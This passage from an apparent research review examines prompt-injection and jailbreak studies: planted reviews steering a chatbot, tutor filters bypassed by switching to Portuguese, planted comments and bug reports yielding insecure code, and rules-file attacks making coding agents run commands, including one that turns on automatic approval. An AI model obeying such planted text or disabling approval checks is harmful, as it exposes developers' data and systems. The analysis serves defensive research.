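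The same rule was less reliable against planted text. The researchers stored a concert review falsely saying that the list now included an administration page. When an ordinary visitor asked what people thought of the concert, Llama 3.3 opened the page and passed on the users' details in all ten attempts. The other six models never did. Without the list in the prompt, the planted review had worked on Llama 3.3 in six of ten attempts, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the rule made this model more vulnerable. That conclusion is doubtful because they had also rewritten the review to mention the list. All ten attempts also took place in one conversation, where each answer could influence the next.

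They recommend letting the model choose only which concert to look up, while the application checks that choice and builds the address itself. They also describe a case from a real online shop that shows why such checks matter even when nobody uses a clever message. A visitor asked the shop's chatbot for the contact details on an order, gave an order number, and received another customer's email address, because the shop's software never checked whether he had placed the order. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, so he could have worked through them one by one.

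### Programming tutors

A programming tutor should explain and give hints without handing over the solution. This rule is difficult for a code model to follow because solutions are what it normally produces. It is also hard to enforce in software, because no permission setting can separate a good hint from half an answer the way database permissions separate reading from deleting.

Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues (2023), in *CodeHelp*, describe an early attempt, which they used for 12 weeks in an introductory course with 52 students. The prompt told GPT-3.5 several times not to write code, and the program added the same request to the end of each student's question. The model could still fail to comply, because it was "strongly biased towards providing a complete solution". The researchers therefore added a second pass:

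1. The model writes two answers to each question.
2. A program scores them by whether they contain a block of code or a term the teacher has banned, and keeps the better one.
3. If that answer still contains a block of code, the program sends it to another model with instructions to rewrite it without the code.

Simply deleting the code would have left sentences that still referred to it. The rewriting also depends on a model following a prompt, but this prompt is much easier to follow because the second model receives a finished answer and one instruction, and isn't given the student's message. Even so, the researchers couldn't find a prompt that made their cheaper model rewrite answers reliably, though a more expensive model succeeded in nearly all cases.

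The program looks for blocks of code, so a short solution can get through inside a sentence. Liffiton and colleagues give an example in which a student asks about a function that should remove a letter from a word. The answer contains no code block, but it gives the correct expression with the student's own variable names, and for a one-line beginner's exercise that expression is the solution.

Sheese, Liffiton and colleagues (2023) write in *Patterns of Student Help-Seeking When Using a Large Language Model-Powered Programming Assistant* that CodeHelp will not provide solution code however a student writes the question. This describes the tool's design. The evaluation covered ordinary class use, in which some students pasted in the text of an exercise, and this is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack.

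#### Keeping the tutor on topic

CodeHelp's prompt also told the model to return an error if a question had nothing to do with the course. Otherwise students could have used the tool as a free general-purpose chatbot. Students in the course rarely tested this rule. After removing duplicates, Sheese and colleagues read 2,082 questions and found only three unrelated to the course.

Teachers could set a narrower limit by listing terms to avoid, such as a built-in function that would make an exercise pointless. The model did not always follow the list, so the program checked for these terms as well as for code. In an end-of-course survey, five students said answers sometimes used material they hadn't covered.

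CodeHelp's design also restricts students by treating every question as new and allowing no follow-up, because the researchers expected the model to go astray more often in a longer exchange. This also prevents a student from gradually getting around the tutor's restrictions over several messages. But honest students can't ask about an answer they did not understand, which makes the tool less useful to them.

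#### Passing the filter and getting the answer

In a newer study, *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, Maiorano (2026) compared filters that examine a student's message before the tutor sees it. The test set had 369 attacks and 111 harmless questions, all synthetic, in English and Brazilian Portuguese. Some attacks told the tutor to forget its rules or play a different role. Others encoded the request to disguise it, or asked for the tutor's hidden instructions.

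Maiorano's own filter has layers that search for 30 text patterns typical of attacks, check the text's structure and length, and put markers around the student's code. Another layer looks for repeated attempts within a session, but it had nothing to detect here because every test was a single message. The two outside filters were Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, and NeMo Guardrails, a framework that used GPT-4.1 to check each message in this test.

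| Filter | Attacks let through | Harmless questions blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns only | 69.65% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| Layered filter | 46.34% | 0% | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard | 38.48% | 3.60% | 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 16.22% | 1,471 ms |

Maiorano argues that the layered filter suits a classroom best, because blocking an honest question discourages a student from asking the next one. NeMo Guardrails blocked 18 of the 111 harmless questions, which is too many for a tutor. But the table shows only one setting for each product. With a more permissive setting, NeMo Guardrails let through 2.44% of the attacks and blocked no harmless questions. Prompt Guard with a slightly higher threshold let through 40.65% and also blocked none. Both therefore stopped more attacks than the layered filter without raising more false alarms, which leaves the filter ahead only on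 speed and price. These settings might do slightly worse on new questions, since the comparison used the same test set, and zero false alarms in 111 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7%. The set also contains more than three attacks for every harmless question, far more than a real class would send, which affects how much false positives matter in practice.

The bypass rates count messages that passed the filter, regardless of how the tutor answered. By this definition, a tutor with no filter has a bypass rate of 100% even if it refuses every request. Maiorano treats that baseline as a tutor that students can easily get complete solutions from, but the experiment never tested the attacks on an unfiltered tutor.

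In a follow-up test, Maiorano took the 171 attacks that had passed the layered filter (a bypass rate of 46.34%) and sent them to GPT-4.1 with a tutor's system prompt. The model provider's own safety filter stopped 71 of them, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100 without giving away any code, so the leak rate was zero.

This is a good result for the tutor's prompt, but it makes the layered filter's value harder to judge. The tutor never received the 198 attacks that the filter blocked, so its prompt might have handled them just as well on its own. The result also calls for some caution because an automatic search for text patterns checked the answers for leaks, and Maiorano notes that it could miss subtle hints. Each attack was also a single message that nobody revised after a refusal, whereas a student with a deadline would probably try more than once.

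The filter's performance differed greatly by language, which the averages don't show. The layered filter let through 25.1% of the attacks in English and 73.5% of those in Portuguese. Messages asking the tutor to take on a new role never passed in English but always passed in Portuguese. The filter depends on lists of phrases, and the Portuguese list was too short, so a student could often get past it by switching from English to Portuguese.

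### Harmful requests to coding agents

The users in the examples so far wanted data or answers. A user of a coding agent may instead ask it to write malware, or to run a command that destroys files or sends secrets elsewhere. Developers train their models to refuse such requests. The operator of an agent often rents the model through an online service and can't retrain it, but does control the system prompt. In *SKILLSHIELD* (August 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues investigated how much protection that prompt alone can provide. Their results are some of the best evidence for contextual constraints.

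#### The RedCode benchmark

The attacks come from RedCode, a benchmark published in 2024. The part that tests what an agent does has 27 categories of harmful action, such as reading protected files or opening a machine to remote control, with 30 cases in each. Every case comes in four forms: finished code, code with a message that presents it as part of a lesson, a short description, and detailed steps. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the harmful action in a sealed test environment.

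The other part contains 160 requests for malware from eight families. A language model grades each result from 0 to 10 by how harmful and functional it is. Wu and colleagues used half of each part to create their defence and the other half to test it, on six models from different companies.

#### Turning known attacks into a policy

SkillShield writes a security policy from a collection of attacks. In the proactive method, a model examines each attack and states which concrete check would have stopped it, such as a check for access to password files followed by a network request. In the reactive method, an unprotected agent first attempts the harmful tasks, and the model then works out why the agent carried out the ones it should have refused. This produces more general principles, for example that a claim to be the administrator may be a trick.

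The model then combines these points into one document, taking them in small batches and revising the document after each. The program stops adding material when the document nears 10,000 characters, about 2,400 tokens, and cuts any text beyond that limit. A short opening paragraph tells the agent to refuse a harmful request completely instead of carrying out a safer version of it.

The finished policy has the format of a skill, but SkillShield puts all of it into the system prompt before the session starts. If the agent chose when to load the policy, a malicious first request could persuade the agent to skip it.

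#### What the policy achieved

A single proactive policy covering all the categories reduced the success rate of harmful actions from 67.4% to 43.6%, averaged over the six models. The average severity of malware fell from 3.37 to 0.58. With Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier from Meta that examines each request, the figures were 42.7% and 1.40. The policy did about as well as the classifier on harmful actions and better on malware, without a second model.

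With the reactive version of the policy, harmful actions succeeded in 40.1% of cases overall, but the rate was 7.4% with GPT-oss-120B and 46.7% with the other five models. GPT-oss-120B refused almost nothing, but it failed to complete the harmful tasks it attempted. Wu and colleagues count this as protection, and it does protect the victim. But the policy may simply have made the model worse at using its tools, which would make it less useful to honest users too.

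The proactive policy's effect also depended heavily on the type of request. It reduced the success rate from 62.9% to 16.8% for requests that involve sending data out or controlling a machine remotely, but only from 72.9% to 66.8% for requests that involve insecure cryptography, login checks or input checks. Requests of the second type look much like ordinary programming. The password-reset route with a pasted-together query is more like these than like an obvious theft of data.

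#### Why wider coverage weakens the policy

All policies have the same maximum length, so one that covers all 27 categories has much less room for each category. Wu and colleagues also wrote four medium policies, each covering a group of related categories, and 27 narrow ones, each covering a single category. With the proactive method, harmful actions succeeded in 36.2% of cases under the medium policies and 14.5% under the narrow ones.

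A general coding agent could not achieve the 14.5% rate. The researchers tested each narrow policy only on the category it was written for, so the operator would have to know in advance what kind of attack to expect, which might be possible for a service with one limited job. Any other service would need a classifier to sort incoming requests and choose a policy for each, and SkillShield is deliberately designed to work without one. The researchers therefore treat the narrow policies as an upper bound.

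Lack of space is only part of the explanation. When the researchers pasted narrow policies together for each of the four groups and cut them to the usual length, the success rate was 26.5%, compared with 36.2% for the medium policies the model had written. The model had apparently removed useful details, such as the names of particular tools and file paths, while merging the points. With only six models, the difference could still be chance (p = 0.094). Pasting closed about 45% of the gap between the medium and narrowest policies. Wu and colleagues report 59%, but they measure from the broadest policy. That overstates the effect, because they pasted policies only within the four groups, and this grouping already had an advantage over the broadest policy.

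On DeepSeek V3.2, the narrow policies' results stopped improving at about 6,000 characters, so more space would not have helped them. At 2,000 characters, the policies contained mostly general safety advice, which was enough against explicit requests for malware but not against harmful commands that look like normal work.

Broad policies have an advantage against unfamiliar attacks. The researchers removed one category of attack at a time from the material, wrote a new broad policy from the rest, and tested it on the missing category. On DeepSeek V3.2, 43.9% of those attacks succeeded, compared with 79.0% without a policy. This test is probably the best guide to how the method would handle a new kind of attack, because the main tests used cases from the same 27 categories as the policy.

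#### Requests in disguise

The researchers also tested two known ways of disguising a request. One wraps it in a made-up role and a hypothetical scenario. The other replaces suspicious words with pictures made of text characters. The table shows how often harmful actions succeeded with the proactive policies. The undefended rate for plain requests is slightly lower than 67.4% because it comes from a separate run.

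| Defence | Plain request | Role and scenario | Text pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 68.3% | 47.4% |
| One policy for all categories | 43.6% | 51.5% | 34.6% |
| Four medium policies | 36.2% | 47.1% | 32.0% |
| Narrow policies | 14.5% | 35.0% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7% | 43.2% | 30.6% |

The role and scenario weakened every policy, and the broadest policy did clearly worse than Llama Guard 3. The narrow policies still did better than Llama Guard 3, but their failure rate more than doubled. Protection against malware held up much better, with an average severity of at most 0.68 for every policy under both disguises.

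Prompt Guard gave the most extreme results. It was useless against plain requests, 67.6% of which succeeded, but it stopped nearly all requests disguised with the role and scenario because it recognised the template. Testing it only on requests with that disguise would have made it look almost perfect.

#### The cost to honest users

To measure false alarms, Wu and colleagues gave the six models 731 ordinary programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. With the proactive policy for all categories, the models refused 0.14% of the tasks on average for safety reasons, about one task per model. With the other defences, they refused none.

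The reactive policies stopped more attacks at the narrowest scope, where they reduced the success rate of harmful actions to 10.1%. But they also made models more likely to refuse legitimate work. In the worst case, one of the medium policies made Qwen3-Coder-Next refuse 16.3% of the tasks, compared with 0.27% for the proactive version. The reactive policies describe suspicious intentions in general terms, and some of those descriptions also fit ordinary tasks.

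Each model received the task description and gave one response, and the researchers counted only refusals on safety grounds. They did not check whether an agent with the policy could complete the task, so a low refusal rate does not show that it could. This matters most for GPT-oss, whose failures at harmful tasks might extend to harmless ones.

#### Attacks the study did not include

Wu and colleagues fixed both disguises in advance and did not adapt them to the policy. Someone who knew the policy could look for what it leaves out. The proactive policies list particular commands, paths and libraries, and the researchers acknowledge that an unlisted one may get past them. Adaptive attacks have broken many other prompt-based defences, so the 43.6% is weak evidence of how the policies would perform against a persistent attacker.

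The study also didn't compare its policies with a short, plain instruction to refuse harmful requests. Removing the opening paragraph from the narrow policies made almost no difference on DeepSeek V3.2, which shows that the rest of the policy was enough. But the study didn't test the opening paragraph alone, so an operator can't tell from these results how much of the improvement requires 10,000 characters of detail.

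In principle, the policy could also help when the harmful instruction comes from a file or a web page, because the policy stays in the prompt while the agent reads them. RedCode does not separate instructions by source, and Wu and colleagues make no claim about planted text. The permitted-address experiment is a reason to test this separately, because the same written rule stopped every direct request to Llama 3.3 but failed every time against a planted review.

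## Planted instructions that make the model write insecure code

The planted concert review made a chatbot open a page that was off limits. Planted text can also affect the code a model writes. The model writes code as the developer asked, without misusing any tool, but the code contains a weakness that somebody else wanted there.

### How the weakness gets into a project

In the password-reset example, the attack would go like this:

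1. The attacker publishes the tutorial, with the comment asking for an unsafe query in its helper file. A docstring, the short description at the top of a Python function, would work as well.
2. The developer copies the file into the project, and the assistant adds it to the model's input.
3. The developer asks for a password-reset route and doesn't mention the comment.
4. The model writes the route the way the comment describes.
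5. The developer sees that the route works and publishes it. Anyone who finds the weakness can now use it.

A sandbox or a permission rule would not stop this, because the developer wants the agent to write that file. The attack also avoids the scanners commonly used to check outside code. As Munir and colleagues point out, a malicious package contains harmful code that a scanner can look for. The tutorial's helper file may contain only harmless code and one English sentence, and the weakness doesn't exist until the model writes it. A single popular package can have more than 100,000 dependents, so an attacker could spread such a sentence widely with little effort.

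A planted instruction doesn't have to look suspicious. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) gives the example of library documentation that recommends an outdated hash function for backward compatibility. A reviewer might take this for slightly poor advice.

An attack works only if all five steps succeed, but most experiments start at step 4, with the planted text already in the input. Their success rates are therefore higher than an attacker's chance of getting a weakness into a particular project.

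### Tests on ten open-weight models

Munir and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on 700 small request handlers written in Flask, a Python web framework. Each handler had a gap and a comment describing the code that belonged there. The comments targeted ten classes of weakness, including SQL injection, running a visitor's text as a system command, and reading files outside the permitted folder. Each model completed every handler once and, for comparison, 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments.

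Five automatic detectors checked the completions. They included a small language model and Bandit, a static analyser that searches code for known patterns of weakness without running it. A completion counted as vulnerable if any detector reported a weakness of medium or higher severity. By this measure, 77.4% to 92.3% of the attack completions were vulnerable, depending on the model, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% of the ordinary ones. For every model, at least 86% of the vulnerable attack completions had a weakness of high or critical severity.

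One detector relied on handwritten patterns, which might have matched the requested weaknesses too easily. Without it, the attack rate fell to about 62–79% for eight of the models and 46–54% for the other two, StarCoderBase and CodeLlama-13B. These rates were still far above the rates for ordinary tasks.

#### What the comparison leaves open

Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the 17- to 49-fold increase between the two conditions combines the effect of the planted comment with the effect of using different tasks. Every attack handler passes a visitor's input to a sensitive operation such as a database query, whereas most of the ordinary tasks offer little opportunity to write a vulnerability.

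A better comparison would give the model the same handler twice, once with the insecure comment and once with a safe one. The researchers say they didn't do this because they had no matching safe versions, and because their detectors might flag both versions if the surrounding code already contained the dangerous pattern. The detector problem also affects the main result, since some completions may have counted as vulnerable because of code the model didn't write.

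The prompt is a bigger problem for judging whether a rule would hold. It told the model to complete every part of the code marked with a to-do comment, so the insecure comment was part of the job the user had assigned. That comment was also the only description of what the function should do. One comment, for example, specified a route that runs any system command the visitor names. A model could make this safer by allowing only a short list of commands, but nothing in the prompt suggested this.

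In the password-reset example, the planted comment conflicts with the team's rules file. Munir and colleagues found that these models usually write insecure code when the task description asks for it, but they did not test how often a model would follow a stranger's comment over the developer's own rule.

The models also ran without a system prompt or product filters. They are small and mostly old, and several, including CodeLlama and StarCoderBase, date from 2023. The researchers claim their conclusions only for these ten models.

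#### Base and instruction-tuned models

A base model has only learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests, and one might expect this training to make planted instructions more effective. Munir and colleagues found no sign of that. The four base models averaged 86.5% vulnerable completions and the six tuned models 84.5%. For three model families, they could compare a base model directly with its tuned version:

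| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| Granite 4.0 | 92.3% | 84.1% |

The tuned version did slightly better each time. Ten models are enough to rule out an average difference of more than 10 percentage points between the groups, but too few to rule out one of 5 points. Tuning probably did help somewhat in the Granite pair.

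The high rates for base models make sense because a comment in a source file usually comes just before code that does what the comment describes, so a model that has only learned to continue files will tend to write that code. It doesn't need to treat the comment as an order. This suggests that training a model to refuse bad requests may not be enough, because the insecure completion doesn't look like the answer to a request.

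### How wording and position matter

Del Orbe and colleagues used a neutral prompt as their baseline and varied the planted text. They ran 2,800 trials on CodeT5+, CodeLlama-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, in the versions available in December 2024. The trials covered five weaknesses: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, passwords written into the code, access to the wrong files, and weak cryptography.

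A quarter of the trials had no planted text. The rest were split equally among a direct instruction to write insecure code, a hint (such as a remark that the code is only a quick prototype), and an insecure code example. The table shows how often the model wrote vulnerable code.

| Planted text | CodeT5+ | CodeLlama-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct instruction | 20% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
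| Hint | 20% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Insecure example | 20% | 20.4% | 75% | 10% |

Overall, the researchers report a rise from 3.5% without planted text to 37.4% with it. These averages give the four models equal weight, although each open model had 1,000 trials and GPT-4 only 300. Weighting every trial equally gives a rise from about 5% to 31%. The results also varied widely between models. CodeLlama's rate rose only from 12.0% to 18.3%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 0% to 68.7%.

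The published figures are not fully consistent, so the exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-4's three attack rates in the table average 33%, but its reported overall rate is 40%, and its rates for the five weaknesses average 26%. These three numbers should be the same because the trials were divided equally. At least for GPT-4, the difference between direct instructions and everything else is too large for these discrepancies to explain.

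The two commercial models wrote no vulnerable code without planted text, but they followed direct instructions far more often than the open models. Del Orbe and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may be responsible, but note that they didn't isolate its effect. The three pairs from Munir and colleagues are better evidence because each compares two versions of the same model, and they don't support this explanation. The commercial models may instead have been better at producing whatever the text described.

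#### Phrases and distance

Planted instructions worded as requirements, such as "must use", succeeded in 58.3% of attempts. Those that appealed to compatibility with older software succeeded in 51.7%, and those that mentioned speed or performance in 36.8%. All of these phrases are common in legitimate documentation, so planted ones are hard to spot by eye.

Text also succeeded more often when it was closer to the function, in 62.1% of attempts at 10 to 50 tokens before it, compared with 22.7% at 300 tokens or more away. Munir and colleagues found no such effect. Between 70% and 87% of completions were vulnerable whether the comment was at the top, middle or bottom of the file, though they tried only 30 handlers on two models. The results are compatible, because their handlers were so short that even a comment at the top was close to the gap the model had to fill. Their prompt also told the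 model to look for the comment.

A comment right beside unfinished code, like the one in the tutorial's helper file, is therefore well placed for an attacker. The effect in a large project is less clear, because Del Orbe and colleagues limited the input to 512 tokens, whereas a current coding agent may read many thousands before it writes anything.

An attacker doesn't need to know which model the developer uses. Del Orbe and colleagues took the prompts that had worked at least a quarter of the time on one model and tried them unchanged on the others. Prompts from GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 90% of their success rate on GPT-4, and prompts from the two open models kept between 65% and 82% on the commercial ones. They attribute this transfer to the attention mechanism that all four models share, but similar training data could explain it equally well, since all four learned from large amounts of public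 code.

### Methods that are supposed to make generated code secure

A team worried about planted comments might choose a model that somebody has specially prepared to write secure code. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested three such methods:

- SVEN places a learned sequence of numbers, called a prefix, in front of the prompt. The prefix steers the model towards secure code.
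- SafeCoder gives the model further training on 465 security examples together with ordinary instructions.
- PromSec works on finished code. A model writes the code, a static analyser checks it, and a second network repairs what the analyser finds. PromSec turns the repaired code into a better prompt and repeats the process until the analyser finds nothing or the attempts run out.

These methods also ran on old models. Tessa and colleagues used the original versions of SVEN on CodeGen, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and PromSec on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

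#### Turning security comments into their opposite

For the main attack, GPT-4o added comments hinting at how to avoid a weakness, then replaced them with their opposites. For example, advice to validate the input became an instruction to switch validation off. Another attack rewrote the comments as informal questions from a student, similar to what an inexperienced developer might write without meaning harm.

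The researchers first used each method's own security test. With inverted comments, the share of SVEN's code that passed fell from 93.7% to about 81%, and SafeCoder's fell from 89.0% to 80.6%, but PromSec's score rose from 88% to 95%.

SVEN also has a prefix designed to steer the model towards insecure code. With that prefix, 35.2% of the code passed the security test, and inverted comments raised this to 46.3%. If the model had simply obeyed the comments, the code should have become less secure. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from unfamiliar wording, which weakens the prefix whether it steers towards secure or insecure code.

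#### Code that is secure because it doesn't work

The original tests measured security separately from whether the code worked. Tessa and colleagues then used CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks with unit tests that check both security and function. To pass their combined measure, an output had to pass the unit tests, two static analysers (CodeQL and Bandit) and an assessment by GPT-4o. The table gives the share of expected outputs that passed.

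| Check | Comments | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | Original | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| CodeQL | Inverted | 61.0% | 71.8% | 99.4% |
| Unit tests | Original | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Unit tests | Inverted | 1.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Unit tests | Student's question | 2.1% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Combined | Original | 7.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |
| Combined | Inverted | 9.3% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
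| Combined | Student's question | 3.4% | 4.3% | 15.2% |

The combined rates were already between 7% and 15.5% without an attack, and inverting the comments slightly raised two of the three, though Tessa and colleagues summarise the results as a collapse to between 3% and 17% under attack. The student's question did lower the rates for SVEN and SafeCoder, partly because they often produced no code. SafeCoder produced code in 45.7% of cases, down from 73.4%.

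The combined rate in the published results is also always higher than the unit-test rate. This should be impossible, because an output that passes every check must pass the unit tests. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the combined rate matches GPT-4o's verdicts almost exactly, so the unit tests may not have counted as intended.

The results look different when measured by unit tests alone. Inverted comments lowered SVEN's score from 5.8% to 1.3% and PromSec's from 13.3% to 3.1%, while SafeCoder's hardly changed. By this measure, the attack considerably weakened two of the methods, but all three scored poorly even without it.

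CodeQL's rates were 7 to 22 times the unit-test rates on the original comments. Much of the difference comes from code that doesn't run. Between 37% and 60% of outputs were broken, and a static analyser can pass a broken program because it checks only for dangerous patterns. One task called for a function that reads data from a web request. PromSec's version was written for the wrong kind of object and crashed immediately. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure, which was correct only in the narrow sense that a function that always crashes can't leak much data.

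PromSec is especially prone to this because it keeps revising a program until its own analyser reports no more problems, and removing the difficult part of the program can achieve that. With inverted comments, the share of its output that was broken rose from 60.0% to 70.8%, while its CodeQL score stayed nearly perfect. Tessa and colleagues suggest that confusing input triggers more rounds of repair, which would explain why PromSec's original security score improved under attack.

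The comparison is somewhat unfair because the analysers are not designed to check whether a program works. The unit tests can also fail code for reasons unrelated to security. In another task, PromSec produced a sound script that generates an encryption key, but it failed because the test required a function with a particular name. The results are still a good reason for a team to run the code before trusting a security score.

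### Newer models and finished assistants

No study from 2026 appears to have measured how often a planted comment makes a frontier model or a deployed coding assistant write insecure code. This is a serious gap, because developers mostly use such products. Sun and colleagues found that current agents copy existing flaws. They expect that an attacker could exploit this tendency by planting flawed code, but they didn't test this. Copying a pattern is also different from following an English instruction, which a current model might be more likely to reject.

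*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) lists the code editor Cursor as vulnerable to writing insecure code under injection, but a team can't tell from this how often to expect it. In an older demonstration on GitHub Copilot, *XOXO* (2025), the attacker rewrites code elsewhere in the project without changing what it does, and the rewritten code influences what the assistant generates. A rule to ignore instructions in comments would not cover this attack, because the attack needs no instructions.

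#### Bug reports as the planted text

The closest test on recent models is *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that read a bug report and write a patch. Anyone can file a report on many open-source projects, so an attacker needs no access to the code.

The researchers took 150 real bugs and wrote five malicious reports for each. Every report kept the original description and added a requirement, worded like routine maintenance, for a helper function that contained a security weakness. An attack counted as successful if the patch passed the project's tests and the repaired code called the insecure helper. This happened in 52.5% of attempts with GPT-5-Mini, 54.0% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 48.5% with DeepSeek-R. All three models were among the top five on a leaderboard for automated repair when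 the study began.

Trad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each report and kept it only if it worked on a trial agent. When a report failed, they gave Gemini feedback and had it try again. They did not tailor the reports to these models, but the rates apply to reports that had already worked on one agent.

The weaknesses would also be harder to exploit than the one in the password-reset route, where anyone can type into the email field. Each helper takes the attacker's input from an environment variable, a setting on the machine that runs the program, and an attacker who can change that setting already has some control over the machine.

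Unlike a planted comment, a bug report is the agent's task, so the agent has no separate request from the developer to compare it with. Like the experiment by Munir and colleagues, the test measures how readily an agent does insecure work specified in its task description. A maintainer who reads each report before passing it on could remove the extra requirement, but an automated repair service would not.

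An earlier study, *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025), used similar reports against agents running on Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. Trad and colleagues repeated 100 of its tasks on their own three models, and the attacks succeeded only 18.8 to 26.4% of the time. These rates are weak evidence that the newer models are more resistant, because the earlier attack fits each report to a particular agent and because Trad and colleagues had to reconstruct the reports for four of the five types of weakness.

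The malicious reports generally did not hinder the repair. GPT-5-Mini produced a working fix in 63.5% of cases with them, compared with 55.3% with the original reports, possibly because the added text gave it more detailed guidance. For each of the three models, about three quarters or more of the patches that passed the tests contained the planted weakness, so a maintainer who relied only on the tests would have accepted them.

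## Planted instructions that make a coding agent run commands

The repair agents put the planted weakness into a patch, which a maintainer could still read before accepting. A coding agent can also run commands, and a command may do harm before anyone looks at the agent's work. The agent's terminal usually runs under the developer's account, so an attacker who steers the agent may be able to read the developer's files and passwords, install software or send data to outsiders.

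Suppose the comment in the tutorial's helper file asked the assistant to run a setup step that uploads the developer's access keys. The assistant could run it and then write the password-reset route exactly as the rules file requires, so a reviewer who checked the finished code would find nothing wrong.

Coding agents can ask a person to approve each command before running it, but this becomes tedious, and many developers let the agent run commands automatically. Most of the success rates below come from runs that required no approval.

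### Routes into the agent's input

| Route | Who can write the text | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file | Its publisher, or anyone who can change the repository | At the start of the session |
| Repository documents and issues | Contributors; for issues, often anyone | When the agent opens them |
| Tool description | The tool's supplier | When the agent loads its list of tools |
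| Tool result | The supplier, or whoever wrote the data the tool returns | After each call |
| Skill | Its author | When the user or the model calls for it |

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, list security flaws that researchers have disclosed on several of these routes. In the editor Windsurf, an attacker could plant instructions in a file's name alone, because the editor copied file names into the model's input. In Cursor, an attacker could use one unread message to take over an agent that the user had asked to summarise an inbox or a Slack channel.

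Issues are a convenient place to plant instructions because the attacker needs no access to the code. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes an attack on agents connected to GitHub. The agent's token gives it access to the developer's private repositories as well as the public one, so an instruction in a public issue can make the agent fetch private data. The agent is a confused deputy, like the chatbot that fetched administration pages for a visitor.

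Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing tools to a model and passing results back. Xie and colleagues cite a survey of 67,057 MCP servers in six public registries, which found that the registries barely check submissions. The survey identified 212 servers that attackers could take over from their maintainers and 304 that they could hijack by redirection.

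A Claude Code skill can declare which types of tool it uses, but Maloyan and Namiot point out that it can't declare which files those tools may access. A code-review skill with permission to read files can therefore read any file the agent can, including one that holds passwords.

A flaw in GitHub Copilot allowed planted text to turn off an enforced control. The text made Copilot change the code editor's settings file to turn on automatic approval, so later commands ran without asking the user. Software enforced the approval prompt, but the model could write to the file containing the setting that turned it off. According to Maloyan and Namiot, Microsoft fixed this in August 2025.

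Some flaws on these lists are in the coding tool rather than the model. In Claude Code, a poisoned configuration file could run code before the developer had typed a prompt or been asked whether to trust the project. The model apparently played no part in this, so no instruction in a system prompt could have prevented it.

### AIShellJack

AIShellJack is the framework that Liu and colleagues built for their September 2025 study. It tests only the route through rules files:

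1. The researchers took five rules files from a public collection, covering different languages and types of project, and paired each with a popular open-source project.
2. They took 314 attack tasks from a public library of commands that security teams use to test their detection software. These cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers use.
3. They described each task in neutral technical language, without words such as "steal", and added it to the rules file as a compulsory first step needed for debugging.
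4. A script opened the project in an editor, asked the agent to refactor the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands it ran within three minutes.

Most of the planted texts described a goal, and the agent had to work out which command to run. In one test, the planted text was a request for stored cloud credentials. Cursor searched the whole disk, narrowed the search to the home directory, and then listed the folder where such credentials are usually kept. With a fixed script, the attacker would have needed to know the machine's layout in advance.

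#### Results by editor and model

The researchers tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot in versions from mid-2025, with every command approved automatically. Cursor's automatic mode, which chooses a model itself, carried out 66.9% to 84.1% of the attacks, depending on the project. On the TypeScript project, they also compared five configurations:

| Editor and model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice | 83.4% |
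| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

In the often-quoted range of 41% to 84%, the low figure is for Copilot with Gemini and the high figure is for Cursor's automatic mode on its worst project. Gemini followed planted instructions much more often in Cursor than in Copilot, so the software around the model made a large difference. The exact figures are a little uncertain because the study also gives 73.9% for Cursor with Gemini and ran each test only once.

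When attacks failed, the agent had usually run no commands or only ordinary ones. Agents that flagged a danger didn't always refuse. In one case, Gemini in Cursor called a change to the machine's login settings sensitive and asked the user to review it, but still proposed running the command.

#### How the researchers judged success

A program compared the words in the expected command with those in the commands the agent had run. It counted a success if at least a fifth of the expected words appeared, or if even one matching word was not part of routine setup. Taken literally, the second condition is very lenient, because an agent might use the same search command for its real work.

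Two researchers therefore checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They agreed with the program in 99.1% of cases, which suggests it rarely mistook ordinary work for an attack. They found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. If that share was similar throughout the results, the range for completed attacks would be about 37% to 75%.

The attacks counted as successes also differ widely in seriousness. Tasks that only gather information, such as listing the machine's settings, worked 91.1% of the time in Cursor's automatic mode. Many developers run the same commands every day, and the harm from them depends on what the attacker does next. Tasks that send data out worked 55.6% of the time, the lowest rate of the eleven categories, though that category had only nine tasks.

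#### What made the planted text work

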